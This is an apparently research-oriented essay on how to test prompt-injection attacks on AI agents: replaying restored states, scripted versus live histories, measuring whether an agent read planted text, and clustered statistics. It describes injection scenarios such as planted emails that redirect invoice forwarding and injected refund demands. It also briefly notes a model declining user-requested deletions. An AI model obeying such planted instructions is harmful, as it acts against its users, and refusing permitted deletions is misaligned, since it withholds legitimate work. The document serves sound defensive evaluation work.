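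Counting labels across thousands of transcripts doesn't solve the problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs with and without attacks. In 84.9% of the attacked runs where the agent acted unsafely, the attack came through a service's response rather than through a local file, the agent's memory or a tool description. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks had put the attack there, so the high share alone isn't evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of harm and method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show which route is more dangerous.

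### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should test the claim by running the alternative. The tester restores the agent to a saved state, changes only the part of the history that the claim names, and lets it continue. A transcript can't replace this test because it shows only what happened with that part present.

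They distinguish four kinds of edit:

- Correcting the errors in the history.
- Giving the same words to a different speaker.
- Substituting harmless text of the same length.
- Inserting an error, an outdated value or a faulty summary.

The second kind can have a large effect. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim explicitly when it appeared as a user message, a tool result or a memory than as their own reasoning. A tester who moves a priming turn from the assistant to the user may therefore greatly change how the model responds to it.

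Few studies of agent failures seem to restore a working intermediate state and continue the same agent from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers, and one coder found one paper that did this while the other found three. The coders read summaries of papers on the project's own reading list, so these counts are only a rough guide.

The proposed standard asks researchers to report:

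- The results of continuations from the same restored state with and without the suspected cause, repeated unless replay is exact.
- Whether the claim needs exact replay or only the same distribution of outcomes.
- How closely an unedited restored conversation matches the live one, judged against a margin set in advance.
- Evidence that the check can detect a state that someone has deliberately altered.

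Researchers may estimate causes instead of testing every case if they have validated the estimation method on a representative set of cases tested by intervention. This matters for large benchmarks, where replaying every run could be too expensive. The standard is still a proposal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment with eight versions of an agent's history but have not run it.

### Checking the restored state

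They tested whether saved states can be trusted. They used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, and a fixed program chose the actions so that no language model added randomness. They saved 24 states and confirmed that the restored copies had identical hashes (digital fingerprints of their contents). Five copies of each state, started with the same random seed, behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

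A computer usually draws its random numbers from a sequence that the seed determines, and the snapshots had not saved the run's position in that sequence. The original run was partway through it, but the copies started again from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 states matched. A tester should therefore compare restored copies with the original run as well as with one another, and include the intermediate steps, because the final results agreed in every state even when the steps differed.

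To compare attack success rates, a tester needs continuations that have the same chance of each outcome as the live conversation would, but step-by-step agreement isn't necessary. Restoring the same random-number position every time can even be harmful. If a mailbox search fails at random in one continuation, it may fail in all 50, and the tester will have learned about only one pattern of tool failures.

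Restoring files can fail silently too. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place in another environment, AppWorld, the software kept using the old databases in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

### Replaying the unchanged version

A conversation can end differently each time it is continued, even if it is restored perfectly. Suppose the attack succeeds in 62% of continuations from a given prefix. A tester picks a successful run, removes the earlier forwarding, continues once, and sees the attack fail. The edit may not have caused the failure, because the attack also fails in 38% of continuations with no edit. The tester needs an unchanged-replay control, which restores the same point and continues without edits as many times as the edited version.

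Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for this control. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. But Shah notes that hosted models still vary, because rounding in their calculations can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. At a temperature of 1 with a fixed seed, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a hosted model reproduced none of four replies when they resent the identical request, while a model on a system they controlled reproduced 34 out of 34. Luan and colleagues ran their whole experiment at temperature zero, including the replays that did not reproduce the original failure about a fifth of the time.

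ReplayRCA includes a placebo control in its score. Canale and Soulis had agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries, and kept 62 runs that failed consistently. Another model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action. The score, which they call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

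In one case, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Several models proposed a better email, and with that change the agent succeeded in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five with the original, so the causal repair was 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing a refund one step earlier. With that change the agent never succeeded, compared with three times out of five with the original refund, so the causal repair was −60 points.

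Across all 62 failures, restarting at a random step with the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time. A useless diagnosis could have been credited with those successes if there had been no such placebo to compare against. With the comparison, random steps scored −0.6 points. The control also has to start at the same step as the edit, because recovery rates differ between steps. When the agents restarted from their first irreversible action, they recovered only 3.5% of the time, partly because Canale and Soulis had selected failures with low recovery from that point.

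A positive score shows that an edit helps, but it doesn't identify a single root cause. Canale and Soulis point out that if an agent skips a policy document early on and later pays the wrong refund, correcting either step could repair the run. Likewise, either removing the priming or tightening the system prompt might stop the same injection.

### One turn at a time

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". In another experiment, called Turn Surgery, they replaced one reply at a time. They kept everything before that reply, resent the remaining recorded user messages in order, had the model write a new reply to each, and scored the final answer.

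They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. Of the 237, 157 were scored as pass or fail, and all 157 had originally failed. At least one replacement produced a pass in 48.4% of those.

These figures make single replies look more influential than the evidence warrants, because the researchers compared each replacement with the original run rather than with an unchanged replay. They tried about six replacements per conversation. If an unchanged replay had a 10% chance of turning a failure into a pass, six independent attempts would produce at least one pass in 47% of conversations. The true chance is unknown, but when Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even at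 temperature zero.

The average gain in Turn Surgery, 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1, has the same weakness. A failed pass-or-fail conversation can only stay the same or improve, so chance alone pushes the average up. The experiment that replaced all the earlier replies is more convincing because it also included conversations that had passed. Among its pass-or-fail conversations, 303 of the 595 failures became passes and 195 of the 1,329 passes became failures. Chance would cause some changes in both directions, but it wouldn't raise the expected number of passes.

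### Finding the point of commitment

Causal Agent Replay also changes one step at a time, but it can do so without editing the text. Shah defines five interventions: having the same model choose its action again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or switching to another model from that step on. After each intervention, the tester runs the agent onward many times and estimates the probability of a bad outcome, with a confidence interval.

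Shah's method finds the decisive step by having the model choose again at different steps. However, a new choice at an early step also leads to new choices at every later one. Suppose the support agent decides to pay the refund 60% of the time and, once it has decided to pay, always issues it (invented figures). Restarting at either the order lookup or the decision gives a bad outcome 60% of the time, while restarting after the decision to pay gives one every time. The lookup and the decision therefore seem equally important. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision.

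In a simulated three-step run, the method correctly picked the middle step, where Shah had placed the decisive choice. The published validation consists of artificial cases like this one. They are a reasonable first test because the right answer is known, but real conversations are messier. The demonstrations used mock tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah describes a measure of how faithful the replay is but reports no figure for it.

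When the support agent chooses again at the decision step, the injected demand is still in its context, so the tester can learn when the agent committed to the refund but not whether the demand persuaded it. To learn that, the tester has to remove the demand from the customer's message in the history and compare the continuations with those from an unchanged replay. If the injection arrived through a tool, the tester would replace the tool's result instead.

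### Deleting, replacing or neutralising a turn

Editing a prefix raises the same problems of length and meaning as building any other control. The rest of the conversation may also no longer fit, because it was a response to the original text.

| Edit | What stays the same | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an exchange | The other messages | The context gets shorter and later messages may refer to something missing |
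| Replace it with another exchange | The number of turns, and the length if matched | The new content may have an effect of its own |
| Neutralise the assistant's reply | The user's messages and the order of speakers | The assistant appears to ignore the user |

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to forward an invoice to Maria, the company's accountant, and later writes, "Send her the next one too." If the tester deletes the first exchange, "her" refers to nobody. The assistant may ask who is meant, and the attack may fail because the conversation has become confusing. If the tester instead replaces only the assistant's reply with a neutral "Acknowledged", Maria's name stays in place, but the employee writes as if the assistant had forwarded the first invoice, and the conversation no longer shows that it did.

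Li and colleagues acknowledge that their replay repeated the simulated user's original messages regardless of the model's new replies. The simulated user had originally decided what to reveal next based on the model's replies, and a real user might have asked again or given up. Their results therefore describe the effect of changing the model's replies while the user's messages stay fixed.

Replacing earlier replies with neutral text can also remove content the model could use. When Li and colleagues neutralised all the earlier replies, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149. Scores may have fallen because some models were building on code or working they had written earlier. For priming experiments, replacing the whole exchange with a coherent one on another subject is usually safer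 than neutralising the reply. The later user messages should make sense after either version. If they can't, the tester can have a simulated user write new ones, but the result then includes the effect of the different user messages.

The tester also has to decide whether to keep the assistant's recorded replies between the edit and the attack or generate new ones. Keeping them isolates the effect of the edited text, while generating new ones also includes any effect the edit has through those replies. Both effects are worth studying, but they can differ.

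The tester faces the same choice with the files. Removing the forwarding turns from the history leaves the forwarded invoices in the sent folder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing only the history measures the direct effect of what the agent sees there. That suits a company deciding whether to open a fresh conversation for every email, since doing so wouldn't change the sent folder either. To learn what would have happened if the employee had never asked for the forwarding, the tester should branch before the first request and let the conversation and the mailbox develop from there.

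### Scripted and live histories

In a scripted history, the tester writes all the earlier turns, including the model's replies. In a live history, the model generates its own replies. With a script, every model receives the same words, and the tester can match the primed and neutral versions in length and tone. Live replies are more natural but vary from run to run, and the model may refuse to do what the priming requires.

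Testers who use a script assume that the model treats the invented replies as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. A prefill is text that a tester puts in the assistant's turn, and prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell such text from its own output.

The main experiment used harmless choices, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions and kept only those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejected. The text was either unfinished reasoning, the opening words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether someone had tampered with any of its previous text (detection). They also recorded whether its final answer abandoned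 the inserted position (resistance).

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted complete replies. It never misidentified its own text as inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the reasoning and 66% of the openings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing. When the researchers rewrote inserted text in pirate dialect, Sonnet 4.5 detected it 99.7% of the time and DeepSeek V3 never did.

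The 9% figure is for a complete earlier reply, the closest match to a scripted history. It isn't fully reassuring, because in 28% of those trials Opus 4.5 dropped the inserted position without identifying the text as foreign. It may have recognised the tampering without saying so, or it may have returned to its usual preference. Rewriting the text in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Whether or not the model recognises a scripted reply, that reply may fail to influence it as a real one would.

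Wang and colleagues also asked models about longer transcripts, some their own and some by other models. The brief question was whether the model had written the messages. The detailed question explained how prefilling works and what signs to look for. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on its own transcripts and its accuracy on other models' transcripts, so guessing gives 50%.

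| Model | Coding, brief question | Coding, detailed question | Chat, brief question | Chat, detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 67.0% | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

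No model has a single detection rate, because the results depend so much on the question and the type of transcript. Some correct answers also had little to do with recognising an author. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Sonnet 4.5's programming as its own, apparently because the work had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to tags that the testing software had added when it reloaded saved messages. These tags appeared only in the raw requests to the model, not in the software's transcript viewer.

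### Checking whether the model notices

Those hidden tags are a good reason to inspect the raw requests first, since a frozen prefix also consists of saved and reloaded messages. Testers should then ask the model whether it wrote its earlier replies, but only in a separate continuation from the prefix, so that the question can't affect the attack. They should use several wordings and include live histories as controls. Without those controls, a high detection rate means little. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of a set of transcripts of an AI misbehaving, but the researchers had no comparable transcripts that it had written itself. The wording matters because some questions hint at the answer. For example, the prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply.

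Relying on the model to point out an alteration is a weak check. In a further test by Wang and colleagues, models that just had to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the alteration, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

Experimenters can make scripts less conspicuous. When Wang and colleagues had each model write the inserted text, using five of its own earlier answers as examples, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Resistance fell by less, so a familiar style doesn't guarantee that the model will accept what the text says.

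The tester can often avoid inventing the model's replies by scripting only the user's turns. The model answers them once, and the tester saves the resulting conversation and starts every continuation from it. The replies are then the model's own, though they become foreign text if the tester gives the same conversation to another model. Some experiments still need scripted replies, for instance when the history should show the model forwarding invoices without asking for confirmation, but the model won't do so. In that case, the tester can script a milder kind of priming that the model does accept, and compare the attack's effect after the scripted history with its effect after a live history with the same content. If the two effects differ clearly, results from scripted histories may not apply to real conversations.

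## Checking that the model read the attack

Even a perfectly restored conversation can end before the attack reaches the model. Suppose the planted request is in the third of five unread emails, and the assistant finds what the employee wanted in the first. It answers and stops without opening the others. The tester records a failed attack, just as if the assistant had read the request and refused it.

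Exposure means that the attack text entered the model's context during the run. "Read" is shorthand for this and does not imply that the text had any effect.

### Several ways to fail

An attack can fail because the model refuses it, because the model doesn't react to it, or because the text never reaches the model. An agent may also stop for unrelated reasons. *INFUSE* distinguishes stopping because the agent recognised an injection from stopping because it lacked a permission or hit a software error. It also warns that refusing the user's own task isn't a successful defence, and may be what the attacker wanted if the planted text was meant to stop the work.

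The setup can change how attacks fail. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label 442 attacked runs for each model and setup. A run counted as "resisted" only if the agent considered and rejected the planted text in its visible reasoning.

| Model and setup | Followed | Resisted | No visible reaction | Text absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, no defence | 12.9% | 25.1% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no defence | 12.0% | 44.3% | 43.4% | 0% |
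| Claude Sonnet 4.5, user's request repeated | 5.4% | 23.3% | 71.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, injections filtered out | 5.4% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 52.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 followed the attack equally often under the two defences, but for different reasons. When the software repeated the user's request after each tool result, the model always had the attack in its context but mentioned it less. The filter removed the attack completely in more than half of the runs. In the rest, Sonnet 4.5 followed it about 11% of the time, close to the 12% without a defence. But the remaining attacks weren't a representative sample, because the filter caught most bare demands and missed most false statements of fact.

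A model may consider a text without writing about it, so the lack of a visible reaction doesn't prove that the model overlooked it. Refusals can be ambiguous too. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,560 injection tests on an agent framework. Fixed rules classified 5.6% of the tests as full successes, 2.0% as partial successes and 68.4% as refusals. In another 21.6%, the text reached the model but produced neither success nor refusal. The rules checked only whether the final answer resembled a refusal, so the agent could have been refusing either the attacker or the user.

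### Moving the attack to a later tool

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether an attack works less well when it arrives later in a task. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the study is useful here for its design rather than as a guide to current models. The agent had 20 tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report. Rashidi ran each task once with the attack in the first tool result, once with it in the second, and so on up to the fifth. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's email address, file path or other target appeared in an action the agent took.

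| Attack in | Followed | Read, not followed | Never reached | Success in all runs | Success in runs that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

The success rate across all runs is the share of runs in which the model read the attack, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it followed the attack. For the first tool result, this is 0.90 × 0.67, or 60%. For the second, it is 0.35 × 0.57, or 20%.

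The drop in exposure accounts for 31 to 37 points of that 40-point fall, depending on which change is counted first. If only exposure had fallen, from 90% to 35%, the success rate would have dropped by 37 points, to 23%. If the fall in the share following the attack is counted first, it lowers the success rate to 51%, and the drop in exposure accounts for the remaining 31 points.

The zeros for the fourth and fifth results mostly reflect the choice of tasks. Every task had a planned sequence of exactly three tools, so the agent could reach a fourth or fifth result only by making extra calls. It reached a fourth result in four runs and a fifth in one. Those runs are too few to tell us much about resistance. Even if the model followed the attack 29% of the time, as it did at the third tool, the attack would fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time.

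### Different positions, different tasks

Looking only at runs that read the attack may not solve the problem. In these runs, success falls from 67% to 57% and then 29%. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may create a context that makes a late instruction easier to ignore, but notes that differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern.

Whether the agent reached the second tool depended on the task. When asked what meetings the user had that week, it checked the calendar and answered, so it never saw an attack in the second tool. To summarise a financial report, it had to find the file and then open it, which took it to the second tool. Three of the four successful attacks in the second tool came from the four file tasks. In those tasks, the attack succeeded twice from the first tool and three times from the second, whereas the average across all tasks fell. Four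 tasks are too few to establish a rise, but they show that the falling average needn't hold for a particular kind of task.

Suppose an experiment has ten short tasks that need one tool and ten long tasks that need two. When the model reads the attack, it follows it 80% of the time in short tasks and 40% in long ones, wherever the attack appears. If the attack is in the first tool result, every run reads it and 60% follow it. If it is in the second, only the long tasks read it and 40% follow it. Because of this selection by exposure, the success rate among runs that read the attack falls by 20 points when the short tasks drop out, even though position makes no difference in any task.

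Rashidi recommends screening at least the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks came from there, and also screening the second for file tasks. But the agent often finished the tasks in this set after one call, and in those runs it could not have read an attack in a later result. A company whose agents usually make ten calls should measure exposure in its own tasks before deciding where to screen.

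The exposure counts are approximate as well. Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of tool calls. This can give the wrong answer when an agent uses tools out of order, as happened in one calendar task. In five combinations of task and position, a bug kept the attack out of the tool result. Searching the model's input for the attack text would have revealed both problems.

### A zero with two causes

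Rashidi repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attack never succeeded at any position. With the attack in the first tool result, Haiku called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it couldn't have read the attack. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but never did what the attacker wanted.

The attack wasn't the reason Haiku called no tools in those nine runs, since it also called none in 9 of 20 runs without an attack. The nine runs without an attack included all four tasks in which the user asked Haiku to delete something. Haiku turned down those requests by declining the deletion, saying it lacked permission or suggesting manual steps.

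Rashidi argues that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use its tools, but the data give little support for this. Haiku didn't read the attack in nine of its 20 runs. Its rate would have been 45% if it had read and followed the attack in all nine, and would have stayed at zero if it had followed none. The experiment can't narrow that range without forcing the tool calls.

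### The effect of placing an attack and the effect of reading it

Testers can measure both the effect of placing an attack and the effect of the model reading it. The effect of placing it is the attack's success rate minus that of a sham injection in the same place, across all runs, whether or not the model reads the text. The effect of reading it is the same difference in only the runs where the planted text enters the context. If the email assistant opens the planted message half the time, and the attack succeeds in 30% of all runs and the sham in none, placing the attack has an effect of 30 percentage points and reading it has an effect of 60.

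Comparing only the runs that read the planted text is fair here because the two versions are identical until the assistant opens the message, so the attack can't influence which runs open it. This wouldn't be true if part of the attack appeared in the subject line, where the assistant could see it before choosing what to open.

The comparison is less safe between different setups or kinds of priming, because these can change which runs read the attack. For example, a history of forwarding invoices might make the assistant look through more of the inbox. Suppose it opens the planted message in 50% of runs without that history and 90% with it, and in both cases follows the attack in 40% of the runs where it opens the message. The success rate across all runs then rises from 20% to 36%. That increase is a real effect of priming and a company should care about it, but it comes from the assistant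 opening the message more often, not from its becoming more likely to follow the attack once it reads it. Restricting which messages the assistant can open would address the cause better than training it to be more suspicious.

### Recording what reached the model

A mistake in the test software can keep the model from seeing the attack in nearly every run without producing an error. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark whose software planted an attack only if a free-text label matched one of four fixed phrases. As a result, 39 of 43 attacks never entered the environment, but the software counted every run as an attack.

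The benchmark had nevertheless reported a 62.8% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it counted any use of the tool the attacker wanted, even when the user's task required that tool. When Shaw delivered all 43 attacks and checked the details of each action, the model followed none of them. It had called the tool containing the attack in 41 cases, so a failure to encounter the attacks can't explain the result. Shaw cautions that the model might still follow cruder attacks or ones optimised against it.

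Shaw's replacement software won't start if the place for the attack doesn't exist or if the user's task would never lead the agent to it. It also saves every tool call and result. Both precautions are necessary because an agent can always take an unexpected route. Shaw also gave each model ten trivial tool-use tasks before the security test. One model failed all ten, so Shaw reported its security as unmeasurable instead of crediting it with resisting attacks it was unable to carry out.

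### Following a marker

In systems with several agents, an attack may reach one agent but not the next. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) put a unique random code, called a canary, in each attack and searched for it at four stages. In the main relay test, two agents used the same model. The first read a web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and the second read that summary and sent a report. The table shows how often the code reached each stage.

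| Model | Runs | Read by first agent | Written to memory | Read by second agent | In an outgoing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this test, every code that got into memory also got into an outgoing message. The Claude models' summaries never included the code, so their final score of 0% doesn't measure how the second agent would have responded to the attack.

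A smaller experiment with PDF files produced zeros for three different reasons. GPT-5-mini never called the tool that opened the file. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it but left the code out of its summary. With visible text added to the file, GPT-4o-mini passed the code to the second agent in all three runs, but the second agent never sent it on.

Wang also had GPT-4o-mini write the summary and Haiku read it. The code appeared in Haiku's outgoing message in two of three runs, which Wang takes as a sign that Haiku filters attacks when writing to memory but not when reading from it. Three runs are weak evidence, and another of Wang's tests gave a conflicting result. When the attack was already in memory at the start, Haiku read it in 20 runs and never sent the code.

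Tracking the code can also give the wrong result. A summary could drop the code but keep the instruction in other words, and the method would wrongly record that the attack had disappeared. An agent could also quote the code while warning the user about it, and the method would count that as a successful attack. Wang found no such case among 22 successful text-based attacks checked by hand, but the method doesn't rule it out. Testers should therefore use the code to find the stage where an attack seems to stop, then read what the agent wrote there.

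### Making every run read the attack

The most direct way to equalise exposure is to start each run at the point where the model encounters the attack. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and compared runs that began on the page containing the attack with runs in which the agent had to find that page itself. On 50 tasks, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when the run began on the page and 50% when the agent had to find it. For OpenAI's Operator, the rates were 46% and 10%.

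Exposure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Liao and colleagues chose these 50 tasks because attacks had worked especially well on them when agents started at the page, and had counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Selecting tasks this way probably inflated the success rates for agents that started at the page.

Their inspection of the full-length runs is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 25 of 50 runs against each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.6, but they often failed for different reasons. Sonnet got lost and never reached the page in 15 runs, so the attack succeeded in 25 of the 35 runs that got there, or 71%. Opus always reached the page, and it recognised the attack in all 25 runs where the attack failed.

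Placing an agent directly on the page also changes the history before the attack. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that history by branching from recorded AgentDojo runs at the first step where the attack was in context. Letting models reason before acting lowered attack success for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack was already in context when each continuation began, so reasoning couldn't have caused these differences by changing whether the agent opened the text. However, the starting points came from runs in which Qwen3-8B had reached the attack, so tasks it finished before reaching the attack are missing.

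A tester could measure the effect of position by following Rashidi's suggestions to require the agent to call every tool and to add neutral tool results before the attack. Each task would then produce a result at every position, so the tester could compare positions within the same task. If forced calls would make the setup too artificial, the tester can use runs without an attack to find tasks in which the agent regularly reaches both positions being compared. Choosing tasks from the attacked runs would be riskier, because an early attack may divert the agent from tools it would otherwise have called.

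The report should give the total number of runs, the number in which the agent read the attack, and the number in which it followed the attack. For Rashidi's first position, those are 20, 18 and 12. The 60% success rate across all runs estimates how often placing the attack works in those tasks. The 67% rate among runs in which the agent read the attack is more useful for predicting what would happen if a new feature made the agent open more messages, provided the tasks in which it newly reads the attack resemble those in which it already did.

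## Repeats, sample size and analysis

Twelve successes in 20 runs is a rate of 60%, but with so few runs the true rate could be quite different. Rashidi gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. More runs would narrow the interval, but how much, and what the tester could then claim, depends on whether they use new scenarios or repeat the old ones.

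### What counts as one observation

A scenario is one test case, with its own task, history and attacker's goal. Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios for the email assistant and runs each one 50 times. The attack works nearly every time when the planted message concerns an overdue invoice, and almost never when it concerns payroll. More repeats would make the estimates for those two scenarios more precise, but the tester would learn little about how the assistant handles other emails, and would need more scenarios to make a general claim.

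Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this into a formula. With n scenarios and K runs of each, the variance of the overall success rate is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance of the true success rates between scenarios, and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Repeats shrink only W/K, while new scenarios shrink everything. In Miller's example the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. The table applies those values to four ways of spending 1,000 runs. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the overall rate.

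| Use of 1,000 runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 50 runs each | 6.6 points | ±12.9 points |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 3.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| 500 scenarios, 2 runs each | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |

A formula that treats all 1,000 runs as independent gives 1.6 points in every row, which is only about a quarter of the correct value for the first row.

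The remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats all the runs of one scenario as a group. If every scenario has the same number of runs, the calculation is easy: find the success rate in each scenario, take the standard deviation of those rates, and divide by the square root of the number of scenarios. If the numbers differ, a slightly simplified version of Miller's formula is

SE = (1/N) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

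Here N is the total number of runs, s_ic is 1 if run i of scenario c succeeded and 0 if it failed, and s̄ is the overall success rate. The formula adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them, so if all the runs of a scenario have the same outcome, together they count for little more than one run.

The correction is often large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

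Attacks form groups too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated tools that attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but many were probably rewordings of a few tricks. Researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and tested each version with attacks it had not seen. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other version on 11. This comparison rests on only 40 tasks, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if the 80 results were independent. However, the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

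Which interval to report depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the statistical guidance AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the first row of the table, the tester knows the rate for those 20 scenarios to within about 2.5 points, but the rate for similar scenarios only to within 12.9 points. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates how difficult each question is. These models can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

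There is still little official guidance on attacks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, covers ordinary benchmarks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using a power analysis to plan the number of test items, but excludes red-team tests and agents. The formulas above still apply to injection tests because they need only scores and groups.

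Lowering the model's temperature to remove variation between runs can increase the variation between scenarios and shift the average. Suppose the model makes a single choice, and follows the attack 45% of the time in one scenario and 55% in another. At temperature zero it always makes the likelier choice, so the two scenarios score 0% and 100%. In Miller's example, where the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this triples the variance between scenarios, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the true rates instead run evenly from a third to 100%, the mean rises from 67% at the normal temperature to 75% at zero. Testers should use the temperature of the real product and average over a few runs. Where the model returns a probability for each action, as Jev did in Wu and Lim's experiments, they can analyse the probabilities instead.

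### Two conditions on the same scenarios

Most comparisons in a staged experiment run the same scenarios under two conditions, for example with forwarding turns and with neutral turns before the attack. Scenarios differ greatly in difficulty, and a paired analysis removes that variation from the comparison by comparing each scenario with itself.

For one run per scenario in each condition, the usual method is McNemar's test. The table gives invented results for 40 scenarios.

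| | Attack succeeds after neutral turns | Attack fails after neutral turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds after forwarding turns | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Attack fails after forwarding turns | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

The forwarding turns raise the success rate from 27.5% to 50%. In 25 scenarios both conditions gave the same result, so the paired test uses only the other 15. The attack succeeded only with forwarding turns in 12 of these and only with neutral turns in 3. If the priming made no difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.035. Fisher's exact test, which would suit results from 80 different scenarios, gives 0.066 for the same totals. The paired test is more sensitive here because scenarios that were easy in one condition tended to be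 easy in the other.

With several runs per scenario, the tester should subtract one condition's success rate from the other's within each scenario, then treat the 40 differences as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √40 is the standard error of the average difference. The same method works for the single runs in the table, where each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Their average is 22.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 40. The report should give this interval beside the p-value, because readers deciding what to do about priming need to know that the effect could be small or very large.

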